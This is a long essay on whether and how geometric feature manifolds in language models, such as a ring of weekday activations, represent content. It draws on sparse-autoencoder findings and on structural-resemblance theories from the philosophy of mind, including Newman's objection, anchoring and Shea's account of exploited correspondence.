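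On artificial data in which each point combined positions on four of 48 known shapes, the dictionaries came closest to capture when they could use about four entries per point. When they could use more, they shifted towards dilution. Dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B also showed signs of dilution, since adding entries kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well beyond the number of dimensions it occupied.

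Bhalla and colleagues warn that a researcher who inspects such entries one at a time may find no meaning, or a spurious one. That seems too pessimistic for the week, where the entries do favour particular days. But the labels don't show which entries belong together. To recover the groups, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates, for every pair of entries, whether activity in one makes activity in the other more or less likely, given the activity of all the others. Without using any labels, the model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

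An autoencoder's dictionary entries can also be small groups of directions instead of single ones, as in the block-sparse featurizers that Fel and colleagues introduced. The autoencoder selects a whole group by its combined strength and can then use any position within the subspace that the group spans. On artificial mixtures of shapes, a single group recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in its shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. The data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, so some advantage was to be expected.

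The blocks sometimes fail even under these favourable conditions. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained them on 64 straight and 64 curved features and found that some curved features split between two blocks. The two blocks captured different, nearly orthogonal dimensions of the shape. The splitting persisted even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. Treating subspaces as the unit therefore helps, but a researcher who labels blocks one at a time can still mistake part of a shape for the whole.

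### Two descriptions of one curve

Dictionary entries and shapes may be compatible ways to describe the same representation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary entries that respond to the number of characters in a line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Rebuilding the activations from these ten entries alone closely reproduced the curve for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the entries' directions. An activation's position can be described by where it lies along the curve or by which entries are active and how strongly, so the entries serve as local coordinates for the curve.

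Fel and colleagues report a similar case in InceptionV1, an image classifier with well-known neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. "Detects curves at this angle" can be a correct label for each of these neurons, and they all read from one continuous manifold of curves.

The two descriptions are equivalent only if the labels include how strongly each entry is active. Suppose a line holds 46 characters but the model's state lies at the point on the curve for 52. Both of the entries just mentioned are active, and 46 falls within both ranges, so labels that give only the ranges are correct even though the state misrepresents the count by six characters. The state's position on the curve shows the error, as do the exact strengths of the two entries taken together.

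The descriptions also differ in how simply they explain the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues say that breaking a model into many small features imposes a "complexity tax" on understanding it. To detect that a line is nearly full, Claude 3.5 Haiku must compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Described as features, this comparison is a large set of interactions between count features and width features. The geometric description is that an attention head rotates the curve of counts until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The researchers still relied on labelled features to find the curve, after an attempt with probes and interventions had made little progress. The geometric description also takes a lot of work to produce, and is practical mainly when researchers already know which variable they are looking for.

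### Mallory's pluralism

If both descriptions are correct, the network may have more than one kind of vehicle. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* against looking for a single vehicle or format in neural networks. In a transformer, directions carry content, and so do the distances between activations. Some representations are nominal, like arbitrary ID numbers, and their system of vehicles has no meaningful relation to what they stand for. Others have a structure that mirrors some structure in the world.

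Mallory adds, however, that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network exploits it. Attention heads in a transformer do this when they score pairs of tokens by taking dot products of vectors computed from the tokens' activations. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into one running state and has no operation that compares the vectors for two words in this way. The same distances could therefore exist in both networks but have content only in the transformer.

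The line-breaking head fits this condition well. It compares two activations present in the same run, one for the current count and one for the line width, and how closely they align affects whether the model breaks the line. The weekday loop is a harder case because a sentence that mentions only Monday gives an attention head no Tuesday activation to compare with Monday's. The distances around the loop are therefore between activations that the model produces on different occasions. On Mallory's view, those distances carry content only if some other operation exploits them, such as the one that turns a day and an interval into an answer.

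## Structural resemblance as a theory of content

A theory that grounds content in structural resemblance starts from the relations between things, which single labels leave out. On such a theory, if the weekday ring represents the week, it does so because its points are related to one another as the days are. "Related as" needs a definition, and mathematics has a strict one and a looser one.

### Isomorphism and homomorphism

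A relational structure is a set of things with one or more relations among them. The week is a set of seven days with the relation "next to", which holds between consecutive days, including Sunday and Monday. The ring that Gupta and colleagues found is a second relational structure. Its members are seven average activations, and two are neighbours if the shortest closed route through all seven goes directly from one to the other.

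An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing of the members of two structures that preserves the relations in both directions. Let *V* be the relation among the vehicles, *H* the relation among the things represented, and *f* the pairing. Then, for every two vehicles,

*V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if *H*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂)).

Pairing each point with its own day gives an isomorphism. Monday's point is between Sunday's and Tuesday's, just as Monday is between Sunday and Tuesday, and the same is true of the other six days. If the network had arranged the days alphabetically, this pairing would not be an isomorphism. The ring would run Friday, Monday, Saturday, Sunday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday, and only two of its seven neighbouring pairs (Saturday and Sunday, Tuesday and Wednesday) would be consecutive days.

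Like an isomorphism, a homomorphism preserves relations, but it can send several members of one structure to the same member of the other, and it can leave some members of the other out (Morgan 2013, *Representations gone mental*). For example, if a model had a row of points for Monday to Friday only, a homomorphism from those points into the week would miss Saturday and Sunday. The mapping would be many-to-one if we recorded a point for each sentence instead of an average for each day. Hundreds of points would then map to Monday, and each would count as a neighbour of every point that maps to Tuesday.

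Homomorphism often requires only that related vehicles map to related things, not the reverse. This condition is very weak on its own. If no two points count as neighbours, any assignment of points to days is a homomorphism, because there are no relations to preserve. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea and defines a structural correspondence by the two-way condition above, while still allowing several vehicles to map to one thing. Everything in the represented set must also have a vehicle mapped to it, so the five-point model corresponds to the working week and not to the whole week.

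Most authors require something weaker than isomorphism, partly because isomorphism is symmetric. If it were enough for representation, the week would represent the ring just as the ring represents the week. Nelson Goodman raised this symmetry problem in 1968 as one of his objections to resemblance theories. Homomorphism avoids it, because a homomorphism from one structure to another does not guarantee one in the other direction. But every structure still maps onto itself, so homomorphism does not answer Goodman's further objection that a thing resembles itself without usually representing itself.

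The other reason is that useful representations are incomplete. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, point out that maps simplify and distort, that a more complete internal model takes more resources to run, and that a model fitted too closely to past data predicts badly. They treat structural similarity as a matter of degree. One simple measure counts the pairs of days that a ring correctly places as neighbours or non-neighbours. The alphabetical ring gets 11 of the 21 pairs right, while the actual ring gets all 21. Treating similarity as a matter of degree also makes misrepresentation possible. If representing the week required a perfect match, a ring with two days swapped would not represent the week at all, so it could not misrepresent it.

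### Resemblance in properties and in relations

A wax figure of Abraham Lincoln resembles him by sharing some of his properties, such as his height and the width of his nose. This is first-order resemblance, and it makes a poor theory of mental content. As Morgan says, a mental image of an orange is not orange. Likewise, a neural network's activation for Monday shares no interesting property with a Monday.

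Structural theories rely on second-order resemblance, which is resemblance in the pattern of relations. The relations in the representation can be of the same kind as those they stand for, as on a street map, where distances between marks match distances between places. They can also be of a different kind. On a temperature graph, a higher point means a hotter day, and Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* describes sea charts on which a darker colour means deeper water.

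Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives an example from neural networks. Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three language models with standard colour coordinates based on human perception. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The activations themselves have no colour, so the match is between similarity relations. It was modest but statistically significant.

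### The main versions of the theory

Chris Swoyer gave the idea a general form in 1991. If two things share a structure, one can reason about the first and apply the conclusions to the second, which Swoyer called "surrogative reasoning". For example, someone who had the weekday ring and knew its direction could count three points on from Sunday's and conclude that three days after Sunday is Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* makes accounting for such reasoning a condition on any adequate theory of scientific representation. Swoyer's account is broad enough to cover the reduction of numbers to sets as well as mental representation.

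In a 1996 book, Robert Cummins distinguished a representation's content from its target. Structure alone determines the content. The target is what a system applies the representation to, which depends on what the system is using it for at the time. Error is a mismatch between the two. A visitor who follows a perfect plan of the second floor while standing on the third will get lost. Similarly, a network that used an alphabetical ring to answer calendar questions would be applying an accurate representation of alphabetical order to the wrong target. This account of error is attractive, but its drawback, which Cummins accepts, is that a structure represents everything that shares its form.

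O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, wanted content to help explain behaviour. On a causal theory, a state's content depends on its link to outside causes, but the state affects later processing in the same way whatever caused it. Relations among vehicles, the internal states that carry content, can affect processing because they are inside the system. O'Brien and Opie therefore hold that a system of vehicles represents a set of objects when relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the objects.

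However, a resemblance also depends on the thing represented, which is outside the system. If the week gained an eighth day tomorrow, the ring would affect the next layer exactly as it does today. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that resemblance explains why behaviour succeeds, not the behaviour itself. With an eight-day week, the model would give the same answers as before, but more of them would be wrong.

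In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) asks whether calling an internal state a representation helps explain anything. Ramsey concludes that it mostly does in older theories, which treat thought as computation over symbols, and mostly does not in newer theories, including those based on neural networks. As Morgan explains, the older theories posit internal models that share the structure of some outside system and stand in for it, much as an engineer's scale model does. According to Ramsey, networks mostly contain states that merely respond to things, and many mechanisms that no one calls representations do that too.

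Morgan disputes this description of networks and cites Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 2002 that distances between learned clusters in activation space are "collectively and literally isomorphic with" similarities between categories in the world. The weekday ring is a more exact example of the isomorphism the Churchlands described.

Shea also requires, much as Mallory does, that the relation among the vehicles itself represent a relation. Shea's example of a system that fails this requirement is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which have separate calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. The calls could be ordered to match how high up each predator usually is, but the monkeys don't use any such ordering, so it represents nothing, even though each call represents a predator. As Artiga sets out the view, some component of the system must respond to the relation, and this must help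 explain why the system succeeds. For the ring, the closeness of Monday's point to Tuesday's would have to represent the fact that the two days are consecutive.

### What the theory promises for a manifold

Unlike direction labelling, a structural theory starts from the whole representation rather than its parts. The ring represents the cyclic order of the days, and each point gets its content from its position, so Monday's point represents the day between Sunday and Tuesday. The calendar ring and the alphabetical ring therefore differ in content, although direction labelling would give them the same seven labels. Position alone can't determine which point represents Monday, because every point on a ring has two neighbours and nothing in the pattern singles one out, so something else has to link the points to particular days.

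How much a manifold represents also depends on which relations between its points count. If only order counts, GPT-2's curve of years correctly represents 1998 as coming before 1999. If distance along the curve counts too, the wide gaps between recent years either misrepresent the calendar or represent something else, perhaps how finely the training text distinguishes those years. The geometry fits both readings, and most structural theorists would choose between them by asking which relations the system uses.

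### Do detectors resemble things too?

Some critics deny that structural representations are a different kind of thing from detectors. A detector is a state that reliably occurs when a certain thing is present, like the state that makes a frog snap at a fly. Morgan argues that detectors and structural representations are the same, and Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that they differ only in degree.

Nirshberg and Shapiro imagine a scale whose spring lengthens by a centimetre for each full gram and stays still in between. A longer spring still corresponds to a heavier weight, so the spring's states coarsely mirror the order of weights. The steps then grow to two grams, then four, and eventually 100 kilograms. The last spring is in effect a switch that detects heavy objects, yet its longer state still corresponds to heavier weights, and the resemblance did not disappear at any step. Morgan similarly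 compares the oil light on a dashboard to a fuel gauge with fewer states.

If a detector is the simplest case of a structural representation, a structural theory cannot be much better than a detector theory at settling content. Even the Monday axis would count as a structural representation, because it orders the days by their closeness to Monday.

The argument works less well for cycles. Merging neighbouring days gives a ring with fewer states. In a ring of four, each state still has one that is not its neighbour, but in a ring of three, every state is next to both of the others, so "next to" no longer distinguishes some pairs from others. A two-state Monday detector therefore preserves nothing of the week's cycle, whereas a two-state weight detector preserves a little of the order of weights. This difference helps only with cyclic concepts, because years and character counts are ordered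 like weights.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply more generally that a detector's states may resemble what it detects, but that the resemblance doesn't matter to how the detector works. In an ordinary thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and switches the furnace on or off. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33 °C was closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, the thermostat would work just as well, provided that each shape still occurred at its own temperature and still switched the furnace correctly. Scrambling the relations on a map, by contrast, would make the map useless.

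Nirshberg and Shapiro respond that the scrambled shapes still resemble the temperatures if one reads them with the right key. A picture of a square can be stored as a single row of cells that looks nothing like a square, and a system that reads the row properly recovers all the spatial relations. That seems right about the picture, because the system uses relations among the cells. The thermostat, however, doesn't use relations among its shapes. If a list of separate responses can serve as a key, every device that works will resemble its target, so the resemblance can't explain why it works.

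Artiga suspects that the two sides mean different things by "use". Critics count a structure as used if the system uses the vehicles in it, while defenders probably mean that the system uses the relations among the vehicles. Artiga considers a cell that helps crickets escape from bats, simplified so that it is "on" when there is ultrasound and "off" when there is none. Suppose it fires 50 times faster when on. If the ratio rose to 100 and the cell still switched on and off at the right moments, crickets would escape just as often, so they use the two states but not the relation between them.

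This does not sharply separate simple systems from sophisticated ones. A bee that has learned to associate yellow with nectar succeeds because a connection between two of its internal states matches a real connection between flower colour and food. On Artiga's analysis, the bee uses a relation, even though the mechanism might be just two linked detectors.

The objection is therefore strong against resemblance alone, but much weaker when the system uses the relations in the resembling structure. Suppose two networks contain the same ring of seven points, one for each day of the week. The first could answer calendar questions with seven separate detectors and a table of answers, while the second could answer them by moving around the ring. If we rearranged the points and adjusted whatever recognises each one, the first network would give the same answers as before, but the second would start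 making mistakes.

### Which type of structural representation is a manifold?

Facchin thinks that much of this dispute arises because "structural representation" has been a name for four different things:

- A structural map is a single vehicle whose parts are arranged like the parts of its target, as on a map of Europe.
- A structural simulation is a set of computational states whose transitions mirror relations in the target. A shop's computer simulates its stockroom when it subtracts the items sold from the items in stock.
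- A structural space is the range of states of a graded detector, ordered in the same way as what it detects. A thermometer is the standard example.
- Structural dynamics is a match in timing. The sensor on a garage door is on for exactly as long as something is in the way.

Under this classification, every detector has structural dynamics, and graded detectors also have structural spaces, but no detector is a map or a simulation. Facchin previously argued that detectors are maps but now retracts the claim. Making a spring coarser or finer never turns it into a map, so the argument from degrees does not apply to maps.

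A feature manifold is not a map in this sense either, because its points usually occur on different occasions. The ring is closest to a structural space, but Facchin's definition requires the states to fall in a strict order from lowest to highest, and a cycle has no lowest or highest member. The curves for years and character counts do have such an order. Extending the definition from orders to patterns of relations in general would include the ring. This seems harmless, since Facchin already classes O'Brien and Opie's view, which concerns the states of whole networks, under structural spaces. Corey Maley goes further and argues that structural and analog representation are a single kind, as Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium*.

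One objection is that a structure made up of possible states is too thin to represent anything. Morgan considers a similar reply on Ramsey's behalf, that the relations among a network's activation patterns are merely latent in it. Morgan answers that how a mechanism works matters, not what it looks like at any moment. The example comes from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who observed in 1943 that Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like a tide. This answer seems fair, but a defender of the ring must then show that these latent relations affect how the network works.

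Some manifolds are also less latent than others. GPT-2 stores its token position vectors in its weights, so the whole helix they form exists at once. A sentence that lists all seven days produces seven weekday activations in one run, and an attention head could compare them. These cases are more like maps, although Facchin does not discuss them.

The choice between structural maps and structural spaces affects how much the theory explains. Facchin separates the question of why a vehicle represents one thing and not another from the question of why it is a representation at all. Accounts of structural spaces mostly address the first question, and accounts of structural maps mostly address the second. Treating the ring as a structural space thus gives an account of what it would represent but leaves open whether it represents anything.

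The ring could also belong to a second type, structural simulation. Suppose a model works out which day comes three days after Sunday by starting at Sunday's point and moving three places around the ring. The change from one state to the next then mirrors the passing of the days. If the model instead looks up the answer in a table, the ring is at most a structural space, however neatly its points are arranged.

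## Why resemblance alone does not fix content

If the weekday ring represents something by resembling it, the resemblance has to determine what the ring represents. It can fail to do so in three ways. If any relation counts, the ring resembles every collection of seven things. If only sensible relations count, the ring still resembles the notes of a musical scale as well as the week. Even if we already know that the ring represents the week, its shape does not determine which point is Monday.

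### Newman's argument against Russell

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that all we can know about the physical world beyond our perceptions is its structure. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

For Newman, two systems have the same structure when they are isomorphic. Suppose a drawing has a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, and if the group is connected and everyone knows exactly two others, the drawing is a ring.

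The argument then runs as follows:

1. A collection has a structure only relative to some relation among its members. Seven dots with no lines between them have none.
2. In Russell's logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, whether or not the pairs have anything in common.
3. Take any structure, such as the cycle of the week, and any collection of the right size, such as seven coins. Pair the coins with the days however you like, and let a new relation hold between two coins whenever their days are consecutive. The coins now have the structure of the week.
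4. It is therefore true of every collection of seven things that some relation gives it the structure of the week. Someone who learns this about a collection learns only how many members it has.

Russell's claim about the physical world has this form, because he holds that we know nothing about the relation that structures the world except that it exists. If Newman is right, Russell's theory lets us know only how many things the world contains.

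The same argument works against a careless theory of content, on which a network represents the week whenever some relation among its states has the week's structure. On that theory, any seven states of any network, even an untrained one, would represent the week, and they would also represent any other seven things.

Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, shows how easy it is to build a match of this kind. Suppose the liquid in a thermometer stands 12 cm high at 0 °C, 44 cm at 1 °C and 5 cm at 2 °C. This would be a bad thermometer, but we can still define a relation that holds between 0 and 1 °C and between 1 and 2 °C, and another that holds between 12 and 44 cm and between 44 and 5 cm. The mapping from temperatures to heights carries the first relation into the second, so it is a homomorphism.

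*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates two readings of the argument. On the first, we know only that some relations with a certain structure exist, which is just a claim about how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of particular relations, which is not trivial, but we still don't know which objects stand in them. A theory of content can avoid the first problem by specifying which relations count, but the second remains, and it affects the weekday ring more.

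### Admitting only natural relations

Newman argued that excluding "fictitious" relations would help little, because "real" relations are nearly as plentiful. A fictitious relation is one made up by listing pairs that have nothing in common except being on the list. Suppose we have named four events *a*, α, β and γ, and want a relation that links *a* to each of the others and links no other pair. "Named by a letter from a different alphabet" does this, and it is not just a list of pairs. The relation is trivial, but Newman saw no way to exclude trivial relations when all we know about a relation is which things it holds between.

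We know much more than that about a neural network. Researchers can measure the distances between its activations, and a calendar gives the order of the days, so a theory can specify both relations in advance. Maley does this by requiring a natural relation, meaning the ordering of magnitudes. Higher temperatures must go with taller columns, and the scrambled thermometer fails because its column is 44 cm tall at 1 °C but 5 cm tall at 2 °C.

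The week does not quite fit this requirement. A cycle has no greatest or least member, so the natural relation among the points would have to be distance rather than order. The relation among the days is also partly conventional. One day follows another in nature, but Monday returns after Sunday only because people count days in sevens. A structural theorist can reasonably require natural relations among the vehicles, but requiring them among the things represented might make it impossible to represent the week.

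Machine learning has its own version of Newman's argument. Researchers often use a method called causal abstraction to test whether a network implements an algorithm. They look for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any one-to-one function, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps onto any algorithm.

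They also found such maps in practice. One of their tasks was to identify the recipient in a sentence about giving. They swapped internal states between runs of language models with random weights, and checked whether the outputs changed as an algorithm for the task predicted. With a flexible enough map, the outputs matched the algorithm's predictions every time. The models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the map.

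Most researchers allow only linear maps, which blocks the proof and serves much the same purpose as Newman's "real" relations. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as a model trained. This suggests that the answer is a matter of degree, since the map's complexity is some evidence of what the model has learned.

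Requiring the map to be linear also excludes very little when a concept has only seven values. Seven average activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. An invertible linear map can carry them to any other seven independent points, including points that lie very nearly on a ring in alphabetical order. To rule this out, a theory must also require the map to preserve distances, and Yao, Li and Liu's work on re-describing activation space shows that the choice of distances is itself an assumption.

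A relation can be natural without mattering to the system. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which the neurons in a brain differ slightly in colour. These differences are physically real and might match some relation among things in the animal's surroundings, but no process in the brain responds to them. Requiring relations to be natural helps by excluding made-up matches, but it leaves many matches between natural relations. For this reason, most structural theorists also require the system to use the relation.

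### Other things with the same shape

The remainders of successive whole numbers divided by seven run from 0 to 6 and start again. The notes of a scale run C, D, E, F, G, A, B and start again an octave higher. Seven people at a round table also form a ring, related by who sits next to whom. In each case the members form a single loop in which each has exactly two neighbours, so each structure is isomorphic to the week and to the ring of activations.

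*Structural and indicator representations* (Nirshberg and Shapiro, 2020) makes the same point about maps and thermostats. A map of Madison might also fit another city, Waterbury, and the less detail it has, the more places it fits, including an amusement park or the floor plan of an office. Likewise, the metal strip in a thermostat may bend in step with air pressure as well as temperature. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that a structural theorist must either accept that a structure represents everything it resembles or find something besides resemblance to narrow down what it represents.

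Cummins accepted the first option, but content then no longer explains anything. If the strip represents temperature and pressure alike, the fact that it represents temperature cannot explain why the furnace comes on at the right times.

Comparing more detail, such as distances, would reduce the number of rivals. The steps from E to F and from B to C are half the size of the others in the scale, so an evenly spaced ring matches the remainders exactly but the scale only roughly. However, real activations aren't evenly spaced, and structural theorists such as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept rough matches, so some of the rivals that an exact match would exclude still qualify.

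Some rivals match only by coincidence. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. We can easily dismiss the asteroids because they have nothing to do with the frog's success at anything. The remainders are harder to dismiss because calendars depend on them. If we number the days from some Sunday, counting it as day 0, the remainder on division by seven gives the day of the week. A ring that helps a model answer calendar questions by matching the week therefore also matches the remainders, and the second match explains the correct answers about as well as the first. The statistics of weekday words are another rival that is hard to dismiss.

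### Fourteen ways to read the ring

Suppose we have somehow settled that the ring represents the week. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to pair seven points with seven days. To keep neighbours together, we can give the first point any of the seven days and the next point either of that day's two neighbours, after which there is no choice about the other five. That makes 7 × 2 = 14 pairings. If we number the points and the days from 0 to 6, they are

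*f*(*i*) = *k* + *i* and *f*(*i*) = *k* − *i* (mod 7), for *k* = 0, 1, …, 6.

The pairings with a plus sign are rotations of one another, while those with a minus sign are reflections, which reverse the order of the days. This count is specific to adjacency, and other relations have other symmetries. For example, multiplying every remainder by three preserves addition but separates neighbours.

Wednesday is three days after Sunday. If we rotate the pairing of points with days by one day, this becomes the claim that Thursday is three days after Monday, which is also true. Rotation preserves every truth about intervals, so evidence about intervals cannot reveal which point is Monday. Reflection does not preserve them all. The reflection that leaves Sunday in place swaps Wednesday with Thursday, so the original claim becomes the false claim that Thursday is three days after Sunday, when it is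 three days before.

Adding the order of succession therefore cuts the 14 pairings to seven only if something in the network also has a direction. Distance has no direction, since it is the same from Monday's point to Tuesday's as from Tuesday's to Monday's. Calling the ring "clockwise" doesn't supply one either, because a ring that runs clockwise seen from one side of its plane runs anticlockwise seen from the other, and activation space has no preferred side. The direction would have to come from an operation in the network, such as one that carries each point to the next.

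A curve with two ends is much less symmetrical than a ring. If 100 points on a curve stand for the years 1900 to 1999, only two ways of pairing points with years keep neighbours together, and one of them runs backwards. But the curve matches as many other domains as the ring does, since any hundred things in a row would fit it. Breaking the symmetry and ruling out other domains are therefore separate tasks.

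### Breaking the symmetry with uneven spacing

If distances count and the points are unevenly spaced, some of the 14 pairings will fit better than others. If a model placed Saturday and Sunday closer together than any other neighbouring days, as it might if it learned that both belong to the weekend, only two pairings would match perfectly. One is the correct pairing, and the other is a reflection that swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday and Thursday with Tuesday. Excluding the reflection would take another irregularity that breaks the ring's mirror symmetry. A ring with two irregularities can still be symmetrical. The C major scale, for example, has two short steps, but its pattern of steps is the same going up from D as going down from it.

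Concepts with less regular structure are more promising. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match categories such as cats, dogs and airplanes between image models and language models from distances alone. "Cat", for example, should be closer to "dog" than to "airplane" in both models. For each category, they averaged an image model's outputs over many pictures and a language model's outputs over many descriptions. They then searched for the pairing of averages that best aligned the two sets of distances, without using the known pairs.

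Across 33 image models and 27 language models, this search often matched categories better than chance. Success varied widely with the choice of categories, and Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to select sets that were likely to work. The experiment is good evidence that an irregular structure can identify its members. But the researchers supplied both lists of categories, so the search only had to pair them and never had to choose a domain. On a perfectly even ring, it would have found 14 equally good pairings.

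### Anchoring the points

Anchoring ties particular points to particular things. The obvious anchors for the weekday ring are the inputs, since sentences about Monday produce one point and sentences about Tuesday produce another. Outputs can also tie a point to Monday, if setting the model's activation to that point makes the model write "Monday".

Structural theories need anchors even for their most attractive result, that a calendar ring and an alphabetical ring differ in content. Without their inputs and outputs, both rings are seven points in a loop, and each matches the week perfectly under some pairing of points with days. One ring is alphabetical only because sentences about alphabetically adjacent days, such as Friday and Monday, produce neighbouring points. Direction labelling has the opposite weakness, because it anchors every point but leaves out the order. We need both the anchors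 and the structure to distinguish the two networks.

A few anchors are enough if the structure is in place:

| What we hold fixed | Pairings left |
|---|---|
| Each point has a day of its own | 5,040 |
| Neighbouring points have neighbouring days | 14 |
| Neighbours and the order of succession | 7 |
| Neighbours and one anchored point | 2 |
| Neighbours and two anchored points | 1 |
| Neighbours, the order of succession and one anchored point | 1 |

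Two anchors are enough to fix the pairing without the order of succession, because a reflection of a seven-point ring leaves only one point in place. Picking one pairing out of 5,040 takes about 12.3 bits of information, and the ring's adjacency structure supplies 8.5 of them.

### Does anchoring bring back the indicator theory?

The philosopher Gerard O'Brien, who defends structural resemblance, has proposed that a system's behavioural dispositions "anchor its representing vehicles to particular represented domains". Nirshberg and Shapiro object that Fred Dretske's rival theory already works this way. On Dretske's theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function from how the system uses it. If dispositions determine what a structure represents on O'Brien's account too, resemblance seems to explain less about content than its defenders claimed.

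Nirshberg and Shapiro add that a map of Madison helps only someone who already takes it to be a map of Madison, and that a thermostat's strip installed in a washing machine won't keep a room warm. They conclude that structural theories have lost their main advantage and that a set of indicators would do just as well.

Anchoring does inherit the old problems of fixing content. If inputs are the anchors, the word "Friday" ties a point both to the day and to Robinson Crusoe's companion. The structure can help here, because Crusoe's companion does not come between Thursday and Saturday, so the point's position favours the day. Position can't exclude every disjunctive content. For example, it can't separate the days from the weekday words, which have the same cyclic order. But it does exclude some disjunctions that a lone indicator would leave open.

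The claim that indicators would do just as well is also too strong. A visitor who has found two landmarks on the map of Madison can work out where everything else is, whereas someone with a separate signal for each landmark has to learn them one by one. This advantage matters little for the days of the week, since any large body of text mentions all seven often enough to anchor each one. It matters more for the curve of years, where a year rarely mentioned in the training text could get its content from its place between better-anchored neighbours.

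The result is a mixed theory in which anchors fix the domain and the content of some points, and structure fixes the relations and the content of the remaining points. This theory gives up what Williams calls strong structuralism, the view that only structural correspondence can ground representation. His moderate version allows other relations to ground it too. Nirshberg and Shapiro report that William Ramsey has suggested instead that indication determines what a state represents, while structure explains why it counts as a representation at all. On that view structure has no part in determining content, which seems wrong if two anchors and a ring can determine which days the other five points represent.

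Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, argue that a system can exploit several correspondences at once over the same internal states, and can detect errors by checking whether the correspondences agree. Each correspondence links two classifications, such as the shapes a typewriter prints and the letters of the alphabet, and has to hold for only some of the items in them. Such partial matches are easy to find, so one alone would do little to fix what the states represent. Several together rule out many more candidates, but not those that share all the same correspondences, as days and words for days may.

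The mixed theory also needs a rule for cases where anchors and structure conflict. Suppose a model's ring has the days in calendar order, except that sentences about Monday produce the point in Tuesday's place and sentences about Tuesday produce the point in Monday's. We could say that each point represents the day that produces it, and that the ring has these two days in the wrong order. Or we could say that the order is right and that the model mistakes each of the two days for the other.

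The model's outputs could decide between these descriptions, provided it answers calendar questions by moving around the ring. When asked which day comes before Wednesday, it will move back one place from Wednesday's point, to the point that sentences about Monday produce. If it answers "Monday", that point is linked to Monday in both input and output, and the error is in the order of the days. If it answers "Tuesday", the point represents Tuesday, and the model puts sentences about Monday in the wrong place.

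## Resemblance that the system uses

The way a model computes an answer from a day and an interval matters even when anchors and structure agree. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with a system's functions and then argues that a structural correspondence helps to determine content only if the system exploits it in performing one of them.

### What counts as success

Shea illustrates functions with a simple machine that travels along a line and stops at a point T. One internal state, *r*, varies with the machine's position, and another, *t*, is fixed. The difference δ = *t* − *r* controls the wheels, which stop when δ reaches zero. The machine gets to T from many starting points, and if someone pushes it back, it moves to T again. Reaching T is therefore a robust outcome, meaning one that a system produces in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant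 conditions.

Robustness alone doesn't make T the right place to stop. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop assembled the machine, and another accident then changes *t*, so that the machine reliably goes to a different point. We could call this a failure to reach T or a success at reaching somewhere new, and nothing about the machine makes either description more accurate. Now suppose the machine has been recharging at a power source at T. Its past visits help explain why a machine that goes to T is still running. If it now stops elsewhere, it has failed, and a wrong value of *r* or δ can explain why.

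In Shea's terms, the past visits have stabilised the outcome. Three processes can do this:

- Natural selection stabilises outcomes that helped a creature's ancestors to survive or reproduce, such as catching flies in the case of frogs.
- Persistence stabilises outcomes that have kept an individual organism alive. A bacterium that swims away from harmful chemicals survives to do it again.
- Learning from feedback stabilises outcomes that have reinforced a behaviour. A child whose clapping makes a parent smile will clap more.

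A task function is a robust outcome that one of these processes has stabilised or that a designer intended. Training can therefore give a neural network task functions, though there is disagreement about which ones a language model has. Shea bases functions only on the past because they are meant to explain why a system behaves as it does now, which future benefits can't do.

### From function to content

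Shea's main example of structural content is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. As the rat explores, cells for places near each other come to activate one another. Before the rat takes a route, its place cells sometimes fire in the order of the places along it. Shea supposes that the rat compares several such sequences and chooses the route whose sequence finishes soonest.

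As before, *V* is a relation among vehicles, here how readily one cell activates another, and *H* is a relation among things in the world, here how close two places are. Shea's account then requires four things:

1. *V* corresponds to *H* under some mapping from vehicles to things.
2. Later processing is systematically sensitive to *V*, so that the same relation between different pairs of vehicles has the same kind of effect.
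3. *H* and the things it relates matter to the system's task functions.
4. The correspondence directly explains how the system performs those functions, by way of an algorithm that uses *V*.

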